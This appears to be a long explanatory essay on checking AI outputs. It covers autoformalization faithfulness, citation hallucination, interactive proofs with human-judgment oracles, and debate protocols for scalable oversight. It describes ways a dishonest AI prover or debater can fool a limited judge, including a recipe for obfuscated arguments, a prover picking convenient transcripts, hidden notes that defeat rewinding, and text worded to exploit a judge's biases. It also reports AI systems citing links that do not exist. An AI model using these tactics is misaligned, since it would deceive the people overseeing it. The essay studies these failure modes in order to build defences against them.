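*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) shows how a translation can be wrong without the proof assistant giving any warning. By a theorem of calculus, every continuous function f on a non-empty compact set (on the number line, one that is bounded and includes its endpoints) reaches a maximum. Formally, some point x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. One mistranslation swaps the order, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x). This is true of any function, even one with no maximum, because x can be y itself.

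Lean would accept a one-line proof of the second statement. A user who saw the original English sentence labeled "proved" would believe that the model had proved the theorem. People usually notice when a mistranslation makes a claim false, because nobody can prove it. A mistranslation that makes the claim too weak is more dangerous, because the claim becomes easier to prove. According to Mohammad and Sheikh, 19.4% of the statements produced by a leading translation system differed in meaning from the original.

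The same can happen with Maria's rule. Suppose a model translates it as

limit = $40,000 − 0.3 × (income − $500,000) for incomes above $500,000

and forgets the minimum of $10,000. Maria's limit is still $25,000, so her case doesn't expose the error. For a couple with an income of $620,000, the faulty rule gives $4,000 instead of $10,000, and a proof that the answer follows from the formal rule would pass.

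*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) measured how often such translations give the wrong tax. Models translated tax statutes and the facts of 100 invented cases into the logic language Prolog. The statutes had already been edited to remove ambiguity. GPT-5's programs failed to give a usable answer in 34 cases. In the other 66, they gave the right tax in 53 and the wrong tax in 13, or about one in five.

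Asking GPT-5 for two translations and accepting only matching results left 31 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so about one in seven accepted answers was wrong. Independent errors would rarely have matched. A hand-written version of the statutes and worked examples of similar cases helped more, giving 86 right answers and 9 wrong ones.

Newer models do better. Han and colleagues found that GPT-6 with web search got 66% of tax returns right when it calculated them directly. They then had GPT-6 write the rules as a program, and repaired each function that disagreed with a set of human-written returns. The finished program got every box right on 51 separate returns prepared by accountants, but those returns exercised only about 73% of the program's branches for 2025. An untested branch could still be missing a minimum.

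The code that Han and colleagues print for Maria's deduction also contains a shortcut. The rule depends on *modified* adjusted gross income, but the function uses ordinary adjusted gross income, with a comment that the two are about the same. They differ for some people with foreign income.

### Checking a translation

One way to check a translation from English into a formal statement is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, argue that the model translating it back must not see the original, because it might then describe what the formal statement was supposed to mean. In their system, one model describes the formal statement and a second compares that description with the requirement. In one example, a program was supposed to remove the first item of a list, but its contract described removing the last. The first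 model's description mentioned the last item, and the second model flagged the difference.

Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of English and formal statements. They averaged the share of faithful translations that the method accepted and the share of unfaithful ones that it flagged. This average ranged from 88% to 93% across four formal languages, compared with 80% to 84% when a single model saw both texts. Most of the gain came from rejecting fewer faithful translations. In Lean, the method still missed about 12% of the unfaithful ones. The benefit also shrank with stronger judges, and it almost disappeared for the strongest in a variant that also showed the judge the formal statement. All 182 faulty program contracts in the test had passed formal verification.

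*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes a system that compares the two English texts clause by clause and also runs tests on the code. With a fairly small model, these checks raised the share of returned translations that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of tasks and from 64% to 85% on another. If two plausible translations remain, the system shows the user a concrete case where they differ, and the user chooses the intended result. For Maria's rule, the question could be whether a couple with an income of $620,000 should have a limit of $10,000 or $4,000. A tax adviser could answer that without reading any code. In the experiments, a program that had the right answer supplied the user's replies.

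A program can take over the comparison if the model translates the English description back into formal language. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent and treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful translation. If the first translation drops the $10,000 minimum, an accurate description of it will omit the minimum too, and the second translation will agree with the first even though both are wrong.

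Equivalence testing gives stronger evidence when someone has a trusted formal version to compare with. Han and colleagues used it on 50 boxes from a tax program written by Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Code proved that 43 matched the human-written version for every input, and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences came from errors by Opus. The seventh came from an error in the human version, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 amount where the instructions said $200,000. The test would have missed this error if Opus had made it too.

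Logical equivalence is too weak a test of whether two theorems have the same meaning. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi et al., 2026) points out that "5 is prime" and "the square root of 2 is irrational" are logically equivalent because both are provable. A prover can derive each from the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly, so the test becomes less useful as provers improve. With two of the four prompts tested, a language model "proved" equivalence for about 40% of non-equivalent pairs.

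Their remedy is to accept only proofs that turn one statement into the other by permitted steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from the library. A program that enforced this rule accepted none of 104 non-equivalent pairs and, with the best prompt, 81% of 407 equivalent ones. Stronger provers can raise the 81% without any change to the permitted steps.

Without a trusted version to compare against, a checker can test a translation's consequences. Mohammad and Sheikh have a model list claims that should or should not follow from the English sentence, and then try to prove them from the formal translation. For Maria's rule, one such claim is that no joint return has a limit below $10,000. On statements altered by fixed rules, this test caught 89.6% of mistranslations with a false-alarm rate of 3%. At the same false-alarm rate, a model that judged the translation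 directly caught 63.3%, and back-translation caught 58.9%. The test still relies on a model to choose the right consequences and translate them.

Checking a translation is harder when its correctness depends on context. A mathematics textbook may state early on that its theorems cover both real and complex numbers. A translation that restricts a later theorem to complex numbers is then wrong, but it will look fine by itself. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gave models the relevant context and asked them to find each such defect. GPT-6 Astra found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. When the researchers withheld context needed to decide, Astra identified the context as insufficient in only 28.2% of cases.

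### Citations as witnesses

A citation is the most familiar certificate for a claim in prose. A program can check part of it by confirming that the cited page exists and that a quotation appears there word for word. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited pages existed, using links supplied by ten AI systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Between 5% and 18% of the links did not work. Between 3% and 13% of the links did not work and also had no record in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so those pages had probably never existed.

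Rao and colleagues then gave three models an 83-line program that tests links, and let the models correct their own answers. The share of confirmed broken links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. Another 10% to 20% of links remained undecided, mostly because websites block automated visitors or require payment.

A working link may still lead to a page that does not support the claim. *DeepTRACE* (2025) examined deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. GPT-5's agent did best, but 12.5% of its statements had no support in its sources, and only 79.1% of its citations were accurate. For the other agents, the share of unsupported statements ranged from about 54% to 98%. These systems are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

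Measuring support also takes judgment, starting with which sentences need a source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) has a model make that decision and discards the sentences the model marks as exempt. If the model wrongly exempts a sentence, any unsupported claim in it is not counted in the error rate.

An exact quotation can also mislead. The model could have quoted Maria the official limit of "$40,000" and left out the words that follow about income above $500,000. A program would find the quotation in the right document and accept it. The verifier has to understand the passage and know something about Maria's income to notice that the missing words change her answer.

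## When the computation depends on human judgment

Only someone with judgment can tell whether a quotation misleads, and a long task may involve thousands of such decisions. Suppose the delivery company received 10,000 complaints last year and wants to know whether most of them were justified. A manager judging one complaint a minute would need more than four working weeks. An AI model answers much sooner, and the manager has an afternoon to check its answer.

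Theorists model the manager as an oracle, a function O that takes a question and returns yes or no. Every party can question the oracle, but nobody can see how it reaches its answers. The rest of the task is an ordinary program C, which decides what to ask and combines the answers. C^O(x) denotes its result on the input x. The prover claims that C^O(x) = a, and the verifier has to check this with far fewer questions than C asks. An oracle can also represent a large database.

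### Where sum-check breaks down

A protocol relativises if its guarantees still hold when every party has access to the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) as saying that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team reasons that people can answer questions, but nobody can write out their judgment as a formula.

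Sum-check does not relativise, because its last step needs the value of O at random field elements. As mentioned earlier, the manager cannot judge a plan in which the variable for an extra van equals 5. The verifier could work out a value from the manager's verdicts on the plan without the van, O(0), and with it, O(1), using the straight line through them:

O(X) = (1 − X)·O(0) + X·O(1).

If the manager rejects the first plan and approves the second, the value at X = 5 is 5. But for a plan with 20 yes-or-no details, the value at a random point depends on the manager's verdicts on more than a million versions of the plan.

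The theorem IP = PSPACE therefore does not relativise either. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the theorem holds if the parties can also ask for the values of such a polynomial.

The AISI team offers its requirement as a heuristic for tasks that depend on human judgment. If a fixed program can check the answer, as with greatest common divisors, non-relativising methods still work. Someone may also find a non-relativising method that works for human judgment, which would help because such methods are often more powerful. A protocol that relativises may still fail for other reasons, such as limits on what the AI models can work out.

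### When one answer decides the result

No protocol can greatly reduce the number of questions for every computation. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved this in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, using a random oracle, whose answers are like independent coin flips. Their hard computation is parity, which means determining whether the number of yes answers is odd.

Suppose the company wanted to know whether the number of justified complaints is odd. If two managers agree on every complaint except one, chosen at random, the right result is "odd" by one manager's judgments and "even" by the other's.

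An honest prover working with the first manager can convince the verifier that the result is "odd". A dishonest prover working with the second manager can send exactly the same messages by running the honest prover's program and reversing the answer about the one complaint on which the managers differ. If the verifier asks about 100 of the 10,000 complaints, it has at most a 1% chance of asking about that one. A verifier that always accepts the honest prover would therefore accept the false claim at least 99% of the time. To reduce the soundness error to 1/3, it would have to ask about at least two-thirds of the complaints.

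The same reasoning applies to a long conversation between prover and verifier. Cryptography does not help either, because the dishonest prover does little more work than the honest one. Barbara and colleagues also proved that, for some claims that a witness exists, the prover has to send about as many bits as the witness contains, even if the verifier may ask many more questions than that.

The proof works only if changing one of the oracle's answers can reverse the result, and if that answer can change while all the others stay the same. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi give single-prover protocols for two cases where one of these conditions fails.

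### Results that tolerate some wrong answers

A computation is ε-robust on an input if its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the manager would find 5,501 of the 10,000 complaints justified. Changing 500 of these verdicts leaves 5,001 justified, which is still a majority, so the result is robust at ε = 5%. If the manager would find only 5,001 justified, a single change would reverse the result.

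When the program can list all its questions in advance, the protocol has four steps:

1. The prover runs the program and records all 10,000 questions and answers in a transcript, which it keeps.
2. The prover and verifier run a proof of proximity for the claim that this transcript leads to the stated result. At the end, the verifier names the places it needs to read.
3. The prover sends the questions and answers at those places. The verifier puts the same questions to the manager and compares the answers.
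4. The prover uses an ordinary interactive proof to show that the program really asks these questions at those places.

Suppose the stated result is false. Because the computation is robust, any transcript that leads to the false result differs from the true one in more than 5% of its entries. The true transcript is therefore so far from every acceptable one that it would almost certainly fail the proof of proximity. To avoid rejection, the prover has to send at least one false entry. Step 3 catches a false answer, and step 4 almost certainly catches a false question.

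Step 4 does not work if later questions depend on earlier answers. For example, the program might ask about compensation only for complaints that the manager found justified. Working out the second-stage questions then requires the manager's answers from the first stage.

The prover could give another proof of proximity for the second-stage questions, but it would show only that they follow from some transcript of first-stage answers close to the true one. The final result may tolerate 500 errors in the transcript, but a particular question may depend on a single earlier answer. The prover could therefore choose whichever nearby transcript suited the places the verifier had asked to read.

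To prevent this, the prover has to send a checksum for each stage at the start. The checksum is a string calculated so that no two transcripts close to the true one have the same checksum. In a small example with seven yes-or-no answers, numbered in binary from 001 to 111, the checksum is the sum of the numbers of all the yes answers, added without carrying. If only answers 001 and 100 are yes, the checksum is 101. Changing answer 010 to yes gives 111, and changing answer 111 to yes instead gives 010.

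Two different transcripts that each contain at most one error differ in one or two places. The numbers of those places never add up to 000, so the checksums must differ. Once the prover has sent the checksum 111, it can use only one of the nearby transcripts. The full protocol uses longer checksums, whose length grows with the number of errors allowed. It works backwards from the last stage, with one proof of proximity for each stage, and ends with an ordinary interactive proof for the first-stage questions.

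In a simpler version that uses cryptography, the prover commits to the transcript with a hash tree and uses Kilian's protocol to show that the committed transcript leads to the stated result. The verifier then opens random entries and checks them with the manager. The root of the tree fixes every stage at once, so the prover does not need to send checksums.

### How many questions the verifier asks

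*How to Avoid Debate* proves a separate theorem for each setting in the table. Here ℓ is the number of judgments, n the length of the input, D the depth of the program written as a circuit, and d the number of stages. The first two protocols have a soundness error of 2^−σ. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors, the length of each question and the overhead of the cryptography.

| Setting | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's running time | Sound against |
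|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known in advance | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Robust, questions in d stages | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | Any prover |
| Robust, with a hash tree | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | Provers that cannot break the cryptography |
| Low-degree oracle | 1 | n | Provers that cannot break the cryptography |

With 10,000 judgments and a tolerance of 5%, 1/ε is 20. The number of questions scales with 1/ε rather than with the number of judgments, though the omitted factors make the actual number larger than 20. The first two protocols save less of the verifier's own computing time, because the verifier's work grows with εℓ, which is 500, times the circuit's depth.

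The hash-tree protocol uses 2/ε spot checks, or 40 in this case. If more than 500 entries are wrong, the chance that all 40 checks miss them is at most 0.95^40, or about 13%. Reducing this to one in a million takes 270 checks, or four and a half hours of the manager's time. But if only one answer in 10,000 can be wrong, even the basic 2/ε comes to 20,000 checks, and the manager might as well judge every complaint.

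### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues let the verifier restart the prover. The verifier saves a copy of the AI model's state just after the model has fixed its transcript, and restores that copy before each request to read part of the transcript. The restored model has no memory of earlier requests, so its answers cannot depend on them and are as fixed as entries in a written table.

This protocol needs no cryptography and is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues consider this an advantage because AI is casting doubt on cryptographic assumptions. They cite two preprints from October 2026, by OpenAI and Anthropic, that present AI-discovered refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. A third preprint, which assumes those results, gives a faster algorithm for the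 problem that elliptic-curve cryptography relies on.

With a tolerance of 5%, each run requires 36 oracle questions and has a soundness error of at most 1/3. After reading the program once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output, plus 1/ε. The guarantee fails if the model can save notes for later use in a file or tool that the verifier does not also restore. The company would have to control the machine or trust whoever does, as it would with two isolated copies of a model.

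Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with a small image classifier in place of a person. The classifier guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. Each program queried the classifier on 256 to 67 million random sets of pixels from one image and took a majority vote. The verifier made a median of 74 to 80 queries at every program size, with a soundness error of about one in a trillion. For the largest programs, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the program.

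The number of questions was low partly because the votes were lopsided. Typically, about 30% of the answers could change without affecting the result. With a tolerance of 5%, reaching the same confidence would take about 555 questions. The team had picked images with clear majorities, and it could calculate the tolerance exactly because it had all the classifier's answers. The delivery company would have to estimate or assume it.

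A majority vote also does not need a prover. As Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could estimate it by sampling about as many answers itself. The manager could likewise judge a few hundred random complaints and ignore the model. The protocol becomes useful when the program does more with the answers than count them, or uses them to choose later questions.

### Oracles that are polynomials

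Robustness is unnecessary if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The proof about parity requires changing one of the oracle's answers while leaving the rest alone, which is impossible here because two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere.

In this protocol, the prover commits to two polynomials, G and F. G(i) is the program's ith question, and F(i) is the answer. The prover shows that the program, given these answers, asks these questions and reaches the stated result. The verifier then picks a random field element u, and the prover reveals G(u) and F(u). With a single question to the oracle, the verifier checks that

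F(u) = O(G(u)).

If any answer is false, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at only a small fraction of the possible values of u. Suppose a program makes 10,000 lookups in a database of about a million yes-or-no entries, each numbered with 20 binary digits. The two sides then have degree at most 200,000. In a field of 2^128 elements, a false answer passes this check with probability below one in 10^33. The guarantee also depends on the commitments, whose security rests on an unproved assumption about lattice problems.

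A person cannot answer the question at G(u), because G(u) usually does not correspond to any real question. The holder of a fixed database can still compute a value there, using the polynomial that passes through the database's entries. For example, suppose the entries at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The polynomial through them is 1 − y + xy, which equals 29 at (5,7). If the second entry were 1, the polynomial would equal 1 everywhere.

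For ordinary records, someone has to read the whole database to calculate the value at a random point. The company could do this for its own delivery records, and each check would take one pass, however many lookups the program makes. It could not do this for the whole web, because nobody has a full copy and it may change during the check. *How to Avoid Debate* presents the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

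### When the manager's answers vary

In all these protocols, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the honest prover can consult it freely. But if the model asked the manager all 10,000 questions, the manager would save no time, so in practice the model has to predict the manager's answers. Some predictions will be wrong, and the manager may also judge the same complaint differently on another day.

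Suppose 2% of the answers in an honest transcript differ from what the manager says during the check. The result is still right, because that is about 200 answers and the result can tolerate 500. But all 40 spot checks would match only about 45% of the time, and all 270 would match less than 1% of the time, so a verifier that rejects after any mismatch would reject most correct results.

With the hash-tree protocol, the company could allow some mismatches. In 1,000 spot checks, the honest transcript would produce an average of about 20, and a transcript that led to a false result would average at least 50. If mismatches were independent, a limit of 33 would separate the two with less than a 1% chance of error in either direction. The manager would have to judge a tenth of the complaints, which would take about 17 hours instead of an afternoon.

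### When the manager is biased

The spot checks test whether the transcript matches the manager's judgment, not whether that judgment is correct. Scattered errors partly cancel out, because some justified complaints are counted as unjustified and some unjustified ones as justified, but systematic errors do not. Suppose 5,501 complaints are justified, but the manager wrongly dismisses 800 of them because they are badly written. The manager then counts only 4,701 justified complaints, and the company concludes that most complaints were unjustified. Every spot check can still pass, because the manager makes the same mistakes during the check.

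AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the biases of human judges as highly correlated over time and between people. Asking three managers instead of one would therefore help less than if their errors were independent. The program, not the model, chooses the questions, but the model may have written the text they are about. A model that drafts a lease could word it to exploit the manager's blind spots. AISI lists preventing questions that exploit such biases as an open problem for debate.

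### Tasks that depend on a few judgments

The main example in *How to Avoid Debate* is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. Taken literally, this task is not robust. If a contract has 10,000 passages and one is wrong, changing the verdict on that passage makes the whole contract pass.

The paper suggests that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by taking the majority answer from several people. This protects against occasional mistakes, but not against a prover that puts all its false answers on one passage. With five people judging each passage, the transcript has 50,000 verdicts, and changing three verdicts on a bad passage can still get it accepted. The company could instead ask whether at least 95% of the passages are correct, but a contract with one disastrous clause might pass that test.

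Even a mostly robust task may depend on a few early decisions. AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one such weak point, such as a misreading of the problem that ruins everything after it. Advice about leasing vans might depend on whether the lease includes insurance. If the company knows which judgments are decisive, the manager can make those directly and leave the rest to spot checks. But AISI notes that it is unrealistic to assume everyone knows where the weak points are in an argument in ordinary language.

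The protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the program C. For the complaints, the description is a list of questions and a rule for counting the answers. For the advice about vans, nobody has written down which judgments matter or how to combine them. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves open how to verify a task without such a description. The company could write a checklist and have the model prove that it followed the list, but the proof would not show that the list leads to good advice.

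## Debate: two competing provers and a limited judge

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who could not have answered it alone picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 for training AI on tasks too complicated for people to assess directly. Both debaters are untrusted provers, and the judge is the verifier. An interactive proof is sound against every prover, but a debate protects the judge only if one of the two debaters competently defends the truth. The protocol needs no algebra, however, so the question can depend on human judgment.

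### What an opponent adds

Alice claims that the first player in a certain board game can force a win within 40 moves, and Bob disputes it. With ten options at each move, there are 10^40 ways to play, and no single game proves the claim. In a debate, Alice plays first against Bob, and the judge looks only at the final position. If the claim is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can stop her. Every problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game of this kind, so two perfect players can settle it in front of a judge that runs in polynomial time.

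A single prover can also prove any claim in PSPACE, but the last step of sum-check requires values that a human judge cannot supply. A debate instead ends with an ordinary question about one position. If only a manager can say who won, the judge can ask the manager, so the debate result relativises. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) give this as the reason for making provers compete in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

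### Cross-examination

In a debate with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A verifier with a single prover would have to ask the manager about at least two-thirds of 10,000 complaints to learn whether the number of justified ones is odd. With two debaters, Alice can write after each complaint whether the number of justified complaints so far is odd or even. If her final answer is false, at least one entry doesn't follow from the previous entry and the manager's verdict on the complaint it follows. Bob points to such an entry, and the manager judges only that complaint.

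Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits the judge has to read. They represent the computation as a circuit whose gates each combine two inputs. The judge reads the number of the gate that Bob disputes, the output Alice claims for it, and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this comes to at most

log₂(s) + 3 bits.

The complaints need 9,999 gates, so Bob's pointer takes 14 bits. The judge reads 17 bits, of which at most two are verdicts on complaints. In any debate where the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, which is 14 here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n.

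Cross-examination can also mean questioning a separate copy of a debater. A dishonest debater may use an ambiguous phrase and later choose whichever meaning is convenient. *Debate update* describes how to counter this by saving a copy of the debater when it makes a statement and letting the opponent question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class that two isolated provers can reach.

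### Debaters with limited computing power

Playing a 40-move game perfectly may require examining more positions than any AI model can. In doubly-efficient debate, if the disputed computation takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of questions a person must answer does not grow with T.

In one version, Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through the computation instead of writing the whole computation out. Bob picks the half that he says contains an error, and they repeat this for the chosen half. After 20 rounds, they have narrowed a dispute about a million steps to a single step. Bob can pick the right half because he can run the program himself.

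People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for judgments that vary at random. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close to her prediction.

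This version requires that the result not be too sensitive to the raters. If their probabilities shift by at most δ, the probability of the final result must not shift by more than Kδ. The number of questions grows with K² but not with the length of the review. Even at K = 1, though, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers. Those constants are presumably better suited to the proof than to an experiment.

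The more serious limitation is that Alice must be able to write an argument whose every step a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may have learned shortcuts that make its own reasoning much shorter than any version a person could follow. If its reasoning has 1,000 steps and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000, the full explanation has a million steps. Letting Alice write only her own 1,000 steps and then explain the one that Bob disputes would cut the total to 2,000, which makes this approach tempting.

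### Obfuscated arguments

This shortcut fails if Bob knows that Alice's argument is wrong but not which step to dispute. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran into the problem when they had people debate physics questions, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The debaters assigned to the wrong answer could often build an argument whose fatal error neither side could find. *Debate update* calls these obfuscated arguments and gives a recipe for them:

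1. Choose a claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the claim, if accepted, would support your answer.
3. Repeat this many times.

After ten rounds, a debater with a wrong answer would have about five false claims to build on, without knowing which five. The honest debater can only reply that each step has some chance of being wrong. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

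Factoring shows why more intelligence may not help. A quick test can prove that a 2,048-bit number has factors without finding any. Alice can still claim that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. Both debaters know that at least one of these statements is false, but if Bob could always tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would fool a judge for long, because it looks so unlike an honest one, but the physics arguments did not have that giveaway.

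They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking randomly chosen steps would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be either short enough to check this way or robust enough that its conclusion is false only when many steps are false. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

A protocol first published in June 2025 removes Bob's duty to find the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, have him estimate probabilities instead:

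1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

In each round, Alice gains if she correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error and loses if she gets it wrong. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, knowing that exactly one is false but not which one. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true but is certain that they are not all true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is zero, so she can't benefit from an error she can't locate.

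Bob could use the same tactic against a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim, so an honest Alice needs an argument that survives small doubts. In the protocol, an argument is ρ-stable if, at every step, changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε.

If Alice answers honestly and her argument is ρ-stable, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. If she lies, some Bob can keep her average reward close to zero, whether or not her argument is stable. Unstable arguments therefore make the protocol less useful but not less safe. But with ρ = 4 and d = 5, the honest reward is only 1/4,096, so a developer might need thousands of debates to distinguish honest answers from lies.

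The guarantee holds only on average over a collection of questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to any particular one. Bob's strategy also has to be chosen in response to Alice's, and the computation he needs includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, about a billion for q = 10. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists. But nobody can run its procedure for constructing him, because it requires the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him.

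The main theorem in an earlier preprint was also wrong, because the preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake, corrected the definition, and are now co-authors.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes admired the technical work but did not think the result should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found its title a bit misleading. In her view, the difficulty had always been accepting good arguments that resemble obfuscated ones, since a judge can easily be safe by rejecting both. A stability requirement excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She did not think the protocol solved the examples from her own debates.

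Irving agreed with her assessment and said that most later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related protocols, suggested that the result should perhaps matter more to people who had doubted that debate could be safe at all. He thought the practical question was what training with debate would cost. Barnes wanted experiments that used well-informed, well-trained judges and required getting the right answer very reliably, rather than beating a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

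### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gave a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose the claim is that most of the 99 correct, published papers on a question support a certain method, and Alice says that 66 do. If a majority do not, at most 49 support it, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of her 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17/66 chance (just over 1/4) of picking one she lied about. He doesn't have to know which papers those are, so obfuscation gives her no advantage. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the method, one lie could create a false majority.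 Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, and the protocol rejects her argument as too sensitive.

The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Call a set of answers sensitive if changing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each answer a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total weight is ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive set, so if Bob picks each answer with probability tᵢ/ρ, he finds a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ.

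| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would reverse it | ρ | Result if the limit is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | The debate continues |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | Alice loses |
| All 99 steps are correct, and all are needed | 1 | 99 | Alice loses |

At the next level, Alice has to defend Bob's chosen subclaim by breaking it down in the same way. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Each run exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so the judge has to run the debate many times. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that bound is 1/4^5, or 1 in 1,024. Reaching a 99% chance of exposing a lie takes about 4,700 runs, each ending in one human judgment, whereas the full tree has 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, final questions. At a minute per judgment, the runs would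 take the manager about two weeks of full-time work.

Li and colleagues proved that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. When each step has sensitivity at least ρ and the final questions are all different, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε must consult the oracle at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d times. In the example, a 1% error requires just over 1,000 consultations. The bound holds even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole tree, but it counts Bob's consultations as well as the judge's. Cross-examination can still need only one human judgment because Bob checks the entire computation.

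Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol protects the judge on every individual question, and Bob's honest strategy is the same whatever Alice does. It still excludes the kind of argument that worried Barnes. The robust computations discussed earlier are a special case, since a result that tolerates errors in 5% of its answers has a ρ of at most 20.

### Experiments with human and model judges

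Early experiments gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text, and helped more when the debaters were optimised to be persuasive. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

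People's existing beliefs complicate these comparisons. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had judges with strong views about COVID-19 assess factual claims after a debate. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5%.

Carro and colleagues ran a larger study, with 507 people, on ten little-known scientific and technical topics. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated a specific claim in three turns each, with a limit of 100 words per turn, and each person judged one debate. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model that argued for an assigned answer, true or false. The table includes model judges that had no beliefs planted in them:

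| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, is far below the reliability Barnes asked for. Discussing the debate afterwards did not make people more accurate, but voting without discussion did. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant, while Claude's loss was not. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026.

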